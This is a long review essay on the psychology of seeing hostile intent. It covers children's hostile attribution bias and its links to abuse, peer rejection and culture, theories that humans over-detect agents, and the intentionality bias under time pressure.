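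The effect for reactive aggression was 0.36, hardly more than the 0.33 for aggression in general. This small difference is weak evidence against Dodge's view that the bias is specific to reactive aggression, because most aggressive children are reactive to some extent and Verhoef and colleagues deliberately left out results for proactive aggression. They were therefore comparing reactive aggression with a mixture that already included a lot of it. They also couldn't separate the effects of different study features, because some features always occurred together. For example, no study had staged live encounters with children in treatment.

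### What this means for one child

An effect of 0.33 corresponds to a correlation of about .16, so hostile attribution accounts for less than 3% of the variance in aggression. If you picked one aggressive and one nonaggressive child at random, the aggressive child would have the more hostile score about 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Suppose a school tried to find the most aggressive tenth of its pupils by giving everyone the stories and selecting the tenth with the most hostile answers. If both scores follow a normal distribution, about 16% of the selected pupils would be among the most aggressive tenth, and the other 84% would be singled out wrongly. Choosing pupils at random would get 10% right. It would therefore be a mistake to use these stories to screen individual children.

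Poor measurement explains only part of why the link is weak. With an alpha of .73, the average that Verhoef and colleagues report, the standard correction for unreliability raises a correlation of .16 to about .19. A teacher's rating of a child's aggression sums up months of encounters, so in studies that use such ratings, the .16 already includes much of the accumulation over time that people sometimes cite to defend small effects.

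### Nine countries

Most of these studies come from a few rich countries, and 63% of the results in the 2019 analysis came from the United States. For *Hostile Attributional Bias and Aggressive Behavior in Global Context* (2015), Dodge, Malone and colleagues followed 1,299 children, half of them girls, for four years from about age 8. The children lived in China, Colombia, Italy, Jordan, Kenya, the Philippines, Sweden, Thailand and the United States. The researchers sorted them into 12 groups, treating Rome and Naples separately and dividing the American sample into Black, white and Hispanic children.

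In the third year, each child heard ten stories. In one, another child bumps into you from behind and you land in a puddle in your new shoes. For each story, the child chose between "accident" and "on purpose", then picked one of three responses, one of which was aggressive. In the second, third and fourth years, mothers and children separately completed a 20-item questionnaire about the child's aggression, though some groups did not complete it in the fourth.

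Children said they would retaliate in 19.6% of the stories where they saw hostile intent and in 3.7% of those where they saw an accident. The association was significant in all 12 groups. Every child responded to ten stories, so the researchers could compare each child's responses across stories. This rules out explanations based on stable traits, such as temperament, intelligence or a tendency to choose the rudest answer.

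Those percentages imply an odds ratio of about 6, but Dodge and colleagues report one of 1.46 for the within-child comparison, which would raise retaliation from 3.7% to only about 5%. The percentages may pool all the stories from all the children. If so, they partly reflect that some children are both more suspicious and more inclined to retaliate. Without the raw data, it is hard to know whether a child's view of a particular provocation makes a large or modest difference. The children were also predicting their own behaviour right after saying whether the act was deliberate, and may have wanted to sound consistent.

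### Differences between cultural groups

The 12 groups differed considerably:

| Group | Hostile attributions | Would retaliate | Aggression rated by mother | Aggression rated by child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zarqa, Jordan | 54% | 19% | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| Durham, US (Black) | 48% | 10% | 6.9 | 7.7 |
| Naples, Italy | 46% | 13% | 10.3 | 8.2 |
| Rome, Italy | 46% | 15% | 8.0 | 8.1 |
| Durham, US (Hispanic) | 43% | 4% | 8.5 | 7.7 |
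| Chiang Mai, Thailand | 39% | 9% | 6.0 | 8.3 |
| Durham, US (white) | 38% | 4% | 6.9 | 6.6 |
| Medellín, Colombia | 38% | 7% | 9.9 | 6.7 |
| Kisumu, Kenya | 38% | 28% | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| Trollhättan, Sweden | 32% | 3% | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| Manila, Philippines | 29% | 5% | 9.7 | 9.7 |
| Jinan, China | 17% | 3% | 6.0 | 4.4 |

Dodge and colleagues argue that some communities teach children to watch for threats and assume the worst, and that this partly explains why their children are more aggressive. The results from Jordan, Sweden and China fit this argument well, but those from Manila don't. Children there made the second-fewest hostile attributions, yet both they and their mothers reported a lot of aggression. Children in Kisumu saw hostile intent about as often as white children in Durham but were seven times as likely to say they would retaliate, so how often they see hostile intent doesn't explain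 that difference.

Across the 12 group averages in the table, hostile attribution correlates at about .64 with children's ratings of their own aggression but only .39 with their mothers' ratings. With 12 groups, a correlation of .39 could easily be chance. Groups may also differ in how readily people admit to bad behaviour on a questionnaire, which would affect the children's self-ratings and perhaps their answers to the stories. In the researchers' statistical model, group differences in attribution accounted for a significant part of the group differences in aggression. The researchers describe the full chain, from group to attribution to retaliation to aggression, as supported, but it fell just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = .058).

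The researchers also did not measure what parents, schools or the media taught the children, so "culture" here means whatever made the groups differ. They separated Naples from Rome because Naples has a history of organized crime, which might be expected to increase suspicion, but the rates of hostile attribution in the two cities were practically identical.

### Prediction and cause

To find out whether hostile attribution predicts later aggression, Dodge and colleagues controlled for how aggressive each child had been in the second year. With that control, children whose attributions were one standard deviation more hostile in the third year rated themselves 0.18 standard deviations more aggressive. Their mothers rated them 0.04 standard deviations more aggressive, which is indistinguishable from zero. The outcome only partly measured later aggression, because it combined ratings from the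 fourth year with ratings from the third, when the children answered the stories.

In the other direction, children who were more aggressive in the second year made more hostile attributions in the third, and this held for both the mothers' and the children's ratings. The study's evidence that aggression leads to suspicion is, if anything, slightly more consistent than its evidence for the reverse. Dodge and colleagues think both happen, which makes sense because a child who hits others will get hit more often.

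A third factor could also produce both hostile attributions and aggression. Harsh or suspicious parents may pass on a hostile outlook and aggressive habits separately, by example or through their genes, and statistical controls remove only the influences that researchers have measured. Johansson, Rötkönen and Jern (2020), in *Is the association between childhood maltreatment and aggressive behavior mediated*, designed a study of 2,167 Finnish female twins and their sisters to address this problem. If the more suspicious of two sisters is also usually the more aggressive one, the home they shared can't explain the link, and neither can genes if the sisters are identical twins. Even then, one sister might have had a violent boyfriend who made her both suspicious and aggressive. A randomized trial that changes people's attributions and then measures their aggression can rule out such influences,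 provided that it doesn't change anything else that affects aggression.

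## Abused and rejected children: how hostile expectations form and confirm themselves

Researchers can't randomly assign children to abusive parents, so to learn whether abuse makes children suspicious and aggressive, they have to follow children who were and weren't abused and try to rule out other differences between their families. Dodge, Bates and Pettit (1990) did this with 309 children in *Mechanisms in the cycle of violence*.

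### Abuse in the first five years

The children were part of the Child Development Project, which eventually included 585 children from families in Tennessee and Indiana. Most other studies find abused children through child protection agencies, which may mainly know about the worst cases. Their involvement may also harm children, for example by separating them from supportive relatives. The project instead sampled ordinary families before the children started kindergarten, and interviewers privately asked mothers and fathers about the child's past experiences. The interviewers had to warn parents that they would report any current abuse, so some parents presumably didn't mention abuse. If so, the comparison group included some abused children, and the real difference between the groups may be larger than the measured one.

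Separate interviewers told the children stories about provocations. Once school began, observers recorded how the children behaved on the playground, and teachers and classmates rated their aggression. Abused children were more aggressive on all three measures. Abuse still predicted aggression after the researchers accounted for other child and family characteristics, such as temperament and social class.

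Abused children also tended to respond to the stories in ways typical of aggressive children, and Dodge and colleagues wanted to know whether this explained their aggression. The usual test for this kind of explanation, called mediation, has four conditions. Abuse must predict both aggression and biased interpretation, biased interpretation must predict aggression, and the association between abuse and aggression must shrink once the statistical model includes interpretation. In Dodge's later account, every step of processing that the team measured met all four conditions.

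In 1990 the team wrote more cautiously that these patterns "may mediate" the development of aggression. The caution was justified, because the association would also shrink if, for example, shared genes made parents abusive and their children both suspicious and aggressive. Dodge writes that the search for a genetic origin has been futile, but a study of children who live with their biological parents can't separate genes from upbringing. *Some consequences of early harsh discipline* (Weiss, Dodge and colleagues, 1992) found a similar pattern for harsh discipline in two groups of children, but it can't rule out shared genes either.

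In the full sample, interviewers judged that 69 of the 585 children (12%) had suffered abuse. The researchers later scored each child's overall defensiveness, combining vigilance, hostile attribution and readiness to retaliate. On average, abused children scored two thirds of a standard deviation higher than the others in this sample, and one third of a standard deviation higher in the Fast Track sample. A randomly chosen abused child would be more defensive than a randomly chosen other child about 68% of the time in the first sample and 59% in the second. By late adolescence, police had arrested 34% of the abused children and 20% of the others.

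It is harder to say how much of this damage happens because the children become suspicious. Dodge calls the mediation modest, but writes that defensiveness typically accounted for about a quarter of the variance in adult outcomes. That would require a correlation of about .5, which is not modest and is far stronger than the usual link between attribution and aggression. He may mean a quarter of the effect of abuse, in which case the other three quarters would be due to something else.

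Studies disagree about whether hostile attribution by itself helps explain how harsh treatment or violence at home leads to later aggression and other behaviour problems. In one study that Dodge describes, parents' rejection and corporal punishment of their 8-year-olds predicted hostile attributions at age 10, which predicted behaviour problems at 12. But the review *Intergenerational Transmission of Family Violence* describes a study of why children exposed to violence at home are more likely to attack a partner as adults. The aggressive responses they thought of, and how favourably they judged those responses, partly explained the link, but the study found no evidence that hostile attribution contributed.

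### Four-year-olds in Pelotas

The Brazilian birth cohort is harder for the theory to explain. In *Social Information Processing and Aggressive Behavior in Early Childhood*, researchers in Pelotas told 4-year-olds a story about two bear cubs playing with blocks. A third cub asks to join, and one of the two refuses, saying that the teacher allows only two to play. When asked whether the cub who refused was mean, 70.5% of the children said yes, although he had given an innocent reason.

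| Family characteristic | Hostile answers in the lower-risk group | Hostile answers in the higher-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Maltreatment of the child (none or any) | 70.3% | 72.5% |
| Mother's own hostile attributions (lowest or highest third) | 68.6% | 74.5% |
| Antisocial behaviour by parents (none or any) | 68.8% | 74.7% |
| Family income (richest or poorest fifth) | 63.6% | 73.2% |

Only the difference for maltreatment could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that they had too few maltreated children to detect a small effect. That is possible, but with about 400 of them, a true difference of more than about seven percentage points is unlikely. The maltreated children were later more aggressive, by about a third of a standard deviation at age 6 or 7. So maltreatment was linked to aggression in Pelotas, as in the American project, but hostile attribution, at least as measured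 by this one question, doesn't seem to explain the link.

Mothers who saw more hostility had children who saw more of it, as you would expect if children learn this from their parents. But the difference was only six points, and the difference by income was larger, so poverty may have contributed to the attributions of both mothers and children. British studies of this resemblance have had mixed results. In one, mothers' attributions when the child was 18 months old were associated with the child's at age 5, but in another the two were unrelated.

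Hostile answers did not predict aggression at age 6 or 7, but what children said they would do did. Those who said they would hit somebody or kick the blocks later scored 13% higher on aggression, even after the researchers controlled for family and neighbourhood. Seven in ten children gave hostile answers, so those answers can't do much to identify an aggressive minority. If Dodge is right that nearly all children start out with hostile readings, the worrying cases are those who still have them at 8, and a test at age 4 can't identify them. Still, this is one of the largest studies on the subject, and it gives little support to the idea that abuse makes children suspicious early and that this suspicion then makes them aggressive.

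### Rejection by other children

Children can also learn to expect hostility from their classmates. Researchers usually measure rejection by asking everyone in a class whom they like and dislike. They count a child as rejected if many classmates say they dislike the child and few say they like them. According to *Chronic Childhood Peer Rejection is Associated with Heightened Neural Responses*, rejected children tend to stay rejected over time and in different settings.

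In *Peer rejection and social information-processing factors* (2003), Dodge and six colleagues followed one sample of 259 children and the 585 children of the Child Development Project. Early rejection predicted growing aggression, but only among children already inclined to be aggressive. Biased processing of social situations accounted for part of the effect. Other rejected children may also come to expect hostility from their classmates, but they apparently don't become more aggressive.

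In *Developmental cascades of peer rejection, social information processing biases, and aggression* (2010), Lansford, Malone and colleagues used 12 rounds of measurements of the 585 children, from kindergarten to third grade, to see which problems came first. Rejection and problems in processing social situations each predicted the other later on, and both predicted later aggression. Aggression directly predicted only later rejection, and it affected processing indirectly. This suggests that aggression makes a child more suspicious through how other children respond to it, rather than by itself. Lansford and colleagues call the pattern a snowballing cycle. Their processing measure covered more than hostile attribution, and the order in which problems appear is weaker evidence of cause than an experiment would be. But the repeated measurements do make it less likely that suspicion is just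 a by-product of aggression.

### How a suspicion makes itself true

Leo, who took Owen's half-smile for a smirk when the milk spilled, concludes that Owen attacked him and shoves Owen. Owen knows he was only clumsy, so the shove seems unprovoked and he shoves back. Leo sees this as a second attack from a boy he already suspected, not as a response to his own mistake, and next time he will need even less evidence to assume hostility. The children who were watching conclude that Leo attacks people for no reason, and they begin to leave him out or hit him first. The cycle can also start without an accident. Dodge describes defensive children who walk around scowling, looking for a conflict, and whose teachers scowl back.

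This can distort a child's experience even if the child remembers everything accurately. Suppose other children bump into Leo and Sam ten times each, and two of each boy's ten bumps are deliberate. Sam never retaliates. Leo retaliates five times, and each time the other child deliberately hits him back. Leo has now suffered 15 harmful acts, of which seven (47%) were deliberate, compared with 20% for Sam. If Leo later learned which of the 15 were deliberate, he could correctly say that other children are much more hostile to him than to Sam. He would have to notice that five of the seven attacks followed his own to see that he could have avoided most of them.

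An experiment with adults shows that expecting hostility can produce it in somebody else. In *Behavioral confirmation in social interaction* (1978), Mark Snyder and William Swann had pairs of students compete in a reaction-time game, taking turns with a "noise weapon" that could disturb the opponent. Before the game, the experimenters told one student in each pair that the opponent was hostile or that he was not, choosing the description at random. Students who expected a hostile opponent used louder noise, and the opponents, who knew nothing of the description, used louder noise in return.

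The opponents then each played against somebody new, who knew nothing about them. The experimenters had led some opponents to think that their use of the weapon reflected their personality, and others to think that it was a response to the situation. Only those who put it down to personality kept up the hostility they had learned in the first game. This is worrying for children like Leo, because a boy whose class treats him as a bully may come to see himself as one and act like one with children he has just met.

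Because the descriptions were random, the students' real personalities can't explain the result. This makes the experiment better evidence of cause than any of the studies of children. However, it covers only part of the cycle, because the experimenters supplied the expectation and so couldn't show how people form one. They also supplied a weapon, whereas Leo's classmates have other options, such as walking away.

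The cycle may also be specific to certain pairs of children. Researchers at the University of Delaware hypothesized that attributions and aggression would be more closely linked if they considered which children were interacting, and set out to study pairs of boys who were aggressive to each other. Each boy in such a pair may be right to expect hostility from the other, and studies that use stories about an unnamed classmate would not detect this.

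### Whether the child is right

Dodge describes a child he calls Daryl, who used to wait in his bedroom with his sister for their father to come home. On some nights the father beat him with a strap, and on others he ignored him. Daryl learned to check for the smell of alcohol and for irritation in his father's voice, and found it safest to expect the worst. His expectation was based on good evidence, so it would be strange to call it a bias. Something similar may be true of rejected children whose classmates do pick on them. If these children give more hostile answers to a story, they may be reporting what usually happens to them. In the terms introduced earlier, they would have a high prior of hostility that is accurate where they live.

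Some of the evidence supports this objection. In a 1982 experiment by Dodge and Cynthia Frame, aggressive children were 39% more likely than other children to see hostile intent when they imagined that a peer had provoked them. When the victim in the story was another child, the two groups gave nearly identical answers. If the aggressive children had thought that everybody was malicious, they should have seen malice in both cases. Their answers fit the idea that they had learned that others pick on them in particular, although they may also have judged less carefully when they felt under attack.

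The Child Development Project first asked children about their peers before kindergarten began, which counts against the objection. Their answers predicted aggression toward classmates they hadn't yet met, so hostile classmates can't have caused those answers. The abused children seem to have applied what they learned from adults at home to children at school, who were probably less dangerous. They may already have known some rough children, though, from preschool or the neighbourhood.

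Laboratory tasks with known answers provide better evidence of error. Seth Pollak and Doris Kistler (2002) digitally blended photographs of faces so that an angry expression gradually turned into a fearful or sad one. Physically abused children identified more of the blended faces as angry than other children did. In related experiments, abused children recognized real anger from less information. They seem to have a low threshold for anger, which helps them notice it early but also produces false alarms. Pollak and Kistler regard this low threshold as an adaptation to a dangerous home and a disadvantage elsewhere.

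Dodge and Tomlin (1987) found what looks like a reasoning error, though in aggressive children rather than abused ones. They gave children eight clues about a peer's behaviour, most of which suggested either a hostile or a benign intention, and asked what the peer had intended and why they thought so. Aggressive children remembered fewer of the benign clues. They were also more likely to justify their answers by citing their own past experience, and the more they did this, the less accurate they were. Expecting hostility can be reasonable for a child with their history, but it doesn't justify ignoring evidence about the case at hand.

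To tell whether a child's hostile expectations are accurate, researchers would have to count how often other children harm that child on purpose and compare the count with what the child expects. They would also need to record who started each incident and leave out the acts the child provoked, since retaliation inflates the total, as it did for Leo. Following a child who moves to a safer class would be a more informative test. A child who had learned an accurate expectation should become less suspicious there as evidence accumulates, while a child who disregards benign evidence should not.

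However, even a perfectly rational child might take a long time to change her expectations. For example, a girl might remember 100 harmful acts, 60 of them deliberate, and join a class where only one in ten harmful acts is deliberate. If she gives every act equal weight, she will still think that 52% are deliberate after 20 more, and that 35% are after 100 more. Her arithmetic is correct, but she is wrong to treat the two classes as the same place. Slow change alone therefore wouldn't show that she is ignoring evidence. Researchers would also need to measure how her expectations change from week to week, and whether they differ between her old and new classmates.

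They would also have to stop her from making the new class hostile by her own behaviour. One way is to have her play with partners who follow a script and don't retaliate. Lochman and Dodge (1998), in *Distorted perceptions in dyadic interactions of aggressive and nonaggressive boys*, used part of this design, but with real partners. Before two competitive discussions, boys rated how they expected their partner to behave, and afterwards they rated how he had behaved. If the partners had followed a script, researchers would have known how friendly they were, and could have told whether a boy's second rating followed his partner's behaviour or his own expectation.

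## Moving shapes and the claim that humans over-detect agents

Leo was right that somebody had knocked over the milk, though he may have been wrong about why Owen did it. Some cognitive scientists think people also make a more basic mistake, seeing an agent where there is none. They often cite a 1944 film about two triangles and a disc.

### The film and its viewers

In *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior* (1944), Heider and Simmel wanted to know which features of a movement lead people to see it as somebody's act. They filmed cardboard shapes on a lit sheet of glass, photographing them after each small move. For about two and a half minutes, a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc move around a rectangle with a flap that works like a door. The large triangle bumps the small one repeatedly until the small one stops against a wall. The disc goes into the rectangle, and the large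 triangle follows. Each time the large triangle approaches, the disc moves to another corner. Then the small triangle opens the flap, the disc comes out, and the flap closes with the large triangle inside. Eventually the large triangle comes out and follows the other two around the rectangle twice. After they leave the screen, it breaks the rectangle's walls.

The film is hard to summarize without words such as "approaches" and "follows". Heider and Simmel used some such words themselves because they thought a purely geometrical description would be too complicated to understand. Viewers may do the same largely because goals are a compact way to describe such movements.

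Three groups of female undergraduates watched the film twice. Heider and Simmel asked the 34 women in the first group just to write down what happened. One described the film almost entirely in geometrical terms, though she once called the large triangle "he". The other 33 described living beings, usually people but in two cases birds, and 19 of them told a connected story. In a typical story, a man has arranged to meet a girl, she turns up with another man, and the two men fight.

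The second group's answers show how much viewers agree, but not that viewers spontaneously see the shapes as people, because this group was told to do so. Of the 36 women, 35 described the large triangle as aggressive, bad-tempered or something similar, and half said that two men were fighting over a woman. The third group, of 44, saw the film backwards. Nearly all of them still described human actions, but their stories varied much more. One woman saw a prisoner escaping from his executioner, and another saw parents quarrelling over a child. Running the film backwards also reversed who hit whom, because viewers tended to treat whichever shape moved first as the attacker.

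Heider and Simmel made the shapes move as people would. Nearly all the students described the shapes as having intentions, which shapes lack, but this doesn't mean the students were mistaken. Willard and Russell-Wilks (2025), in *Belief as explanation*, argue that the students were describing the scene they thought the experimenters wanted to portray, and the students were right that somebody had planned it. When we say that a cartoon mouse is afraid of a cartoon cat, we don't think the drawing is afraid. Nobody asked the students whether they believed the triangles were alive. Later researchers found that when the movements lack some of these agent-like cues, viewers stop seeing agents and struggle to make sense of the film. The experiment therefore shows that people readily describe motion in terms of goals when it resembles the motion of an agent. To show that people see agents too often,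 researchers would need movements that nobody designed to look purposeful.

### Guthrie, Barrett and the cost of missing a predator

Stewart Guthrie proposed in 1980 that religion is a by-product of errors in perception. He argued that people must constantly interpret ambiguous sights and sounds, and that they try a humanlike explanation first because other people matter most to them. *Predictive coding in agency detection* (Andersen, 2019) quotes his remark that somebody walking in the woods does better to mistake a boulder for a bear than a bear for a boulder. In his view, evolution gave people a low threshold for detecting agents, and gods and spirits are among the resulting false alarms.

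The psychologist Justin Barrett gave the supposed mechanism its usual name, the hyperactive (or hypersensitive) agency detection device, in *Exploring the natural foundations of religion* (2000). His version differs from Guthrie's in two ways that affect how researchers can test it. Guthrie thinks the bias operates more or less all the time, while Barrett thinks it gets stronger when people are hunting or feel hunted. Barrett's claim about religion also became more modest. In 2008, he and Jonathan Lanman accepted that people dismiss most false alarms, and suggested that the rest encourage beliefs already present in the culture. For example, someone who has heard about forest spirits may become more confident that they exist after hearing an unexplained noise in the forest.

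The evolutionary part of the argument is a case of error management theory. Haselton and Nettle (2006), in *The Paranoid Optimist*, apply this theory to many kinds of judgment. They argue that if one kind of error harmed our ancestors more than the other, natural selection should have favoured a bias toward the less harmful error.

The underlying arithmetic is simple. Suppose an ancestor hears a rustle in the grass and can flee or stay. Let p be the probability that a predator made the noise, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Fleeing costs (1 − p) × F on average, and staying costs p × M. Fleeing is cheaper when:

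p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm does 1 unit of harm and a miss does 99, the ancestor should flee whenever p exceeds 1%. The same rule gave a 25% threshold for being on guard when missing an attack was three times as bad as making a false accusation. The table gives the total harm from each policy over 1,000 rustles.

| Rustles made by a predator | Always flee | Always stay |
|---|---|---|
| 50 in 1,000 (5%) | 950 | 4,950 |
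| 5 in 1,000 (0.5%) | 995 | 495 |

### Cautious action without exaggerated belief

In the first row of the table, the ancestor should flee every time, although 95% of the alarms will be false. The ancestor could correctly believe that the noise was probably the wind and still flee, because a 5% chance of being eaten is too high. An observer might conclude from this behavior that the ancestor mistakes every noise for a predator.

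McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The subtleties of error management*, complain that supporters of error management theory are vague about what they mean by a bias. If they mean only that people act cautiously, the theory reduces to a version of expected utility theory, the standard account of how to choose by weighing outcomes by their probabilities. The new and interesting claim is that evolution distorted the beliefs themselves, but McKay and Efferson point out that this requires the further assumption that something limits people's capacity to form accurate Bayesian beliefs.

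The second row of the table shows why the assumption matters. An ancestor who correctly believes the risk is 0.5% stays put and loses 495. One who has the same 1% threshold but exaggerates the risk to 5% flees every time and loses 995. The exaggeration does harm because the low threshold already accounts for the danger. Exaggeration could help an animal that couldn't use a low threshold. For example, if an animal fled only when it thought a predator was more likely than not to be there, then to flee at a 1% risk it would have to treat that risk as 50%, multiplying the odds by 99. Human ancestors may have had such a limitation, but the fact that missing a predator is worse than fleeing needlessly doesn't show that they did.

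For Guthrie and Barrett, the distinction is crucial. Somebody who runs from a rustle while thinking it was probably the wind has acquired no reason to believe in spirits. Their explanation of religion needs people to believe, at least briefly, that an agent was there. (The distinction also matters to anyone designing an AI agent, because an agent can back up its files against a small risk of sabotage without believing that other agents are saboteurs.)

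It also makes the theory harder to test, because jumpy behaviour can have several causes. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, list three hypotheses about why people hold unjustified beliefs and make harmful choices: the costs they face today, biases that evolved under ancestral costs, and learning from what others choose. A villager could avoid a wood after dark for any of these reasons.

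### Looking for a walker among moving dots

To test for over-detection in the laboratory, researchers need to know whether each display contains an agent. One common task uses 12 white dots that mark the joints of a walking person. In half of the displays the dots form a walker, and in the other half the same moving dots are scattered around the screen. Researchers add other moving dots as visual noise, and participants report whether they saw a walker.

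Signal detection analysis then separates participants' skill at the task from their readiness to say "yes". If people have a hyperactive agency-detection device, they should be biased toward "yes", presumably more so when the display is hard to read or they are frightened.

Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019), in *The boundary conditions of the hypersensitive agency detection device*, ran six experiments with 233 people to test whether threat made people more likely to detect agents. In the first, 30 people saw either a threatening picture, such as a snake or a gun, or an equally exciting one, such as a skydiver, before each display of dots. In other experiments, participants did the task while listening to frightening or neutral classical music. In one, they watched moving shapes instead of dots and judged whether the shapes were moving intentionally. In the last, they listened for a human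 agent in noise while virtual reality put them in a dark basement.

Threat did not increase false detections in any of the six experiments. Participants generally leaned toward answering "no" in every experiment except the one with moving shapes. Their detection scores were also unrelated to their supernatural beliefs.

The results for threat are less damaging to the theory than the participants' tendency to answer "no". Some of the threat manipulations were weak. In the second experiment, people who saw snakes and guns felt no more anxious than people who saw dirty toilets and cockroaches. The threats were also unrelated to the task, since a picture of a snake gives no reason to expect a person among the dots. But a general bias of the kind Guthrie describes shouldn't depend on threat, and these participants tended to err in the opposite direction. A defender could reply that missing a walker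 on a screen had no consequences, so nobody needed to be cautious. That would be a good reply if the theory concerned only deliberate caution, but it is less convincing for an automatic mechanism that supposedly evolved as part of perception.

### Beings in an empty forest

Marc Andersen has proposed a different explanation of false detections, based on the theory of predictive coding. In this theory, the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and corrects itself when it is wrong. It combines prior expectations with incoming evidence roughly as Bayes' rule prescribes, and relies more on the expectations when the evidence is poor. On this account, false detections don't require a special device for detecting agents, and should occur mainly when people expect agents and can't see or hear well.

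Suppose one person expects a walker in 75% of displays and another expects one in 25%. A clear display of scattered dots might be 50 times as likely without a walker as with one. After seeing it, the first person should think there is about a 6% chance of a walker and the second less than 1%, so both will say "no". If the display is so noisy that it is equally likely with or without a walker, their estimates should stay at 75% and 25%. The first person will then say "yes" and the second "no". Neither has made a reasoning error, though at least one started with a false expectation.

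Szymanek, Senderecka and Hohol (2026), in *I see moving people*, ran almost exactly this experiment. They told some of their 74 participants that 75% of the displays contained a walker and told the others 25%, when the true figure was 50%. The group that expected more walkers was more inclined to say "yes". The difference between the groups grew from d = 0.79 at the lowest noise level to d = 1.55 at the highest, as Andersen's account predicts. Noise itself made people more inclined to say "no", which fits poorly with the view that ambiguity triggers the detection of agents.

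It is unclear how much of this happened in perception. Somebody who saw only a mess of dots, but thought that three quarters of the displays contained a walker, could sensibly guess "yes". Participants might also have wanted to please the experimenters. But expectation had almost no effect on the answers of the 26 participants who correctly guessed the study's purpose partway through (d = 0.16, compared with 1.04 for the others). That is evidence against a simple wish to please, although these participants may have been deliberately resisting the suggestion.

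Andersen, Schjødt and colleagues (2019) ran a more lifelike test in a virtual forest. Their preregistered study, *Agency detection in predictive minds*, asked participants to report any beings they detected. The forest contained none, so every report was a false detection. The researchers varied how likely participants thought they were to meet a being and how reliable the sights and sounds were. Participants with high expectations made far more false detections than those with low ones. Less reliable sights and sounds also increased false detections, but by much less.

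Andersen and colleagues think religious belief may therefore lead people to detect agents, rather than the reverse, as Guthrie proposed. A community teaches its members that spirits live in a particular place, the members go there expecting spirits, and some of them detect one in the dark. The experience then seems to confirm the teaching. Leo's suspicions are self-confirming in a similar way, though he provokes real attacks and the visitors need only hear an odd noise in the dark.

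### Does it matter if the beings are hostile?

Andersen's account makes no obvious prediction about danger. If two people expect the same number of beings in a forest, believing that the beings are hostile shouldn't affect how often either person detects one. On Barrett's account, it probably should. Szymanek, Nenadalová and Van Leeuwen (2024), in *Revisiting Feeling of Threat and Agency Detection*, tested this with 199 people who explored a foggy virtual forest containing no agents for five minutes. Unlike Maij and colleagues, they made the agents the source of the threat. Participants heard that the forest's inhabitants were either hostile or neutral, and pressed a button whenever they detected one.

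The hostile description made people more anxious. The hostile group pressed the button 4.9 times on average, compared with 3.1 times in the neutral group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = .060). Szymanek and colleagues conclude that they did not confirm the effect of threat, but their tests also could not show that any effect was too small to matter. One of their models, which excluded a participant who pressed the button 61 times, implies about 46% more detections in the hostile group. That would be a substantial effect if real, so this study leaves the question open. More anxious participants also detected more beings (r = .24), though the correlation can't show whether anxiety caused the detections or hearing footsteps in the fog made people anxious.

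The false detections seem rather mild from participants' descriptions. Most came from sounds, including participants' own virtual footsteps, and only three reports were of seeing a figure. About a third of the participants never pressed the button, even though the researchers had told them the forest was inhabited. Some people in the hostile group imagined predatory animals or Slenderman, a monster from internet horror stories, while some in the neutral group imagined forest fairies. So an expectation of hostility may affect what kind of agent people imagine even if it doesn't affect how often they detect one.

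### How much of the claim survives

There is good evidence that people report agents who aren't there when they expect agents and the sensory information is poor. There is little evidence for the distinctive part of Guthrie's and Barrett's proposal, a built-in bias toward detecting agents that doesn't depend on such expectations. A few studies offer some support, so Willard and Russell-Wilks overstate the case a little when they write that the device has had no supporting evidence in almost 30 years. In a 2013 study by Michiel van Elk, believers in the paranormal were more likely than sceptics to report walkers that weren't there, except in the noisiest displays. Two other sets of studies found that threat increased agency detection, though the threats had little to do with the task. But religious belief was related to detection in three of five further experiments by van Elk and colleagues,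 and noise produced no general bias toward detecting agents.

The forest studies can't rule out a general bias, because the researchers told everyone to look for beings. Szymanek and colleagues suggest that people might learn such a bias by living among other people. Somebody who hears footsteps in an office corridor is usually right to expect a colleague, and may then expect a person in an empty forest too. This prior would be accurate in one place and wrong in another, like the expectations of abused children at a new school, and it would vary with people's histories.

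Belief in gods may also not come from errors in perception. People who see faces in clouds correct the error within about a quarter of a second, and many gods have no body that a moving branch could resemble. Willard and Russell-Wilks propose that people slowly and deliberately attribute minds to things they badly want to explain and can't explain otherwise, such as a drought or an undeserved misfortune. Their theory fits the fact that people tend to stop using gods to explain weather or disease once science explains them. It has had few direct tests, and because it concerns how people explain important events, it doesn't imply that they mistake rustling grass for a predator.

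People may be especially likely to infer an agent when something bad happens. Maij and colleagues describe a 2009 study by Carey Morewedge in which people played a bargaining game and judged whether the other player was a human or a computer. They more often thought it was a human when the outcome was bad for them. Some researchers think that a feeling of lost control has a similar effect. Morewedge's result is closer to hostile attribution than the experiments with dots are, because the players seem to have inferred an agent from the harm itself. Their inference may have been reasonable, though, if they assumed that a computer had nothing to gain by treating them badly.

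## Time pressure and loss of control: do they make people see more intention?

In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset proposed the intentionality bias, the idea that people assume acts are deliberate by default and need effort to override that assumption. The same year, Jennifer Whitson and Adam Galinsky proposed that people who feel they have lost control see patterns that aren't there, including conspiracies. If both proposals were right, people who are hurried, drunk or powerless would presumably be more likely than usual to see ambiguous harm as deliberate.

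### Judging sentences in a hurry

In *It's no accident*, Rosset (2008) gave participants sentences describing acts that people can do on purpose or by accident, such as "He set the house on fire". Participants decided which interpretation fitted each sentence better, and half of them had to answer quickly. The hurried group called significantly more of the acts intentional.

A choice between "on purpose" and "by accident" reminds people that accidents happen, so in a second study Rosset asked people to describe the same acts in their own words. Without the reminder, they interpreted the acts as intentional significantly more often, even when the acts were typically accidents, such as "She broke the vase".

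Her third study used memory as a measure of effort, since people tend to remember things better when they have thought harder about them. One group judged 12 sentences as intentional or unintentional, and another judged the same sentences as pleasant or unpleasant. The group that judged intention later remembered more of the unintentional sentences. Rosset argues that they first had to override the idea that each of these acts was deliberate, whereas nobody starts by assuming that an act is pleasant. Alternatively, accidents may stand out more to people who have been thinking about intentions.

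Rosset explains these results by proposing that people judge intention in two stages. Someone who hears "She woke the baby up" first automatically imagines a woman waking the baby on purpose. They then consider what they know about babies and tired parents, and may conclude that it was an accident. Time pressure cuts this second stage short.

But a hurried person might just be guessing from experience. People do most things on purpose, so "on purpose" is a sensible answer for someone with no time to think. Breaking a vase is usually an accident, so someone guessing from experience should call it one, while someone relying on Rosset's default should call it deliberate. Her second study favours the default, although those participants weren't necessarily in a hurry.

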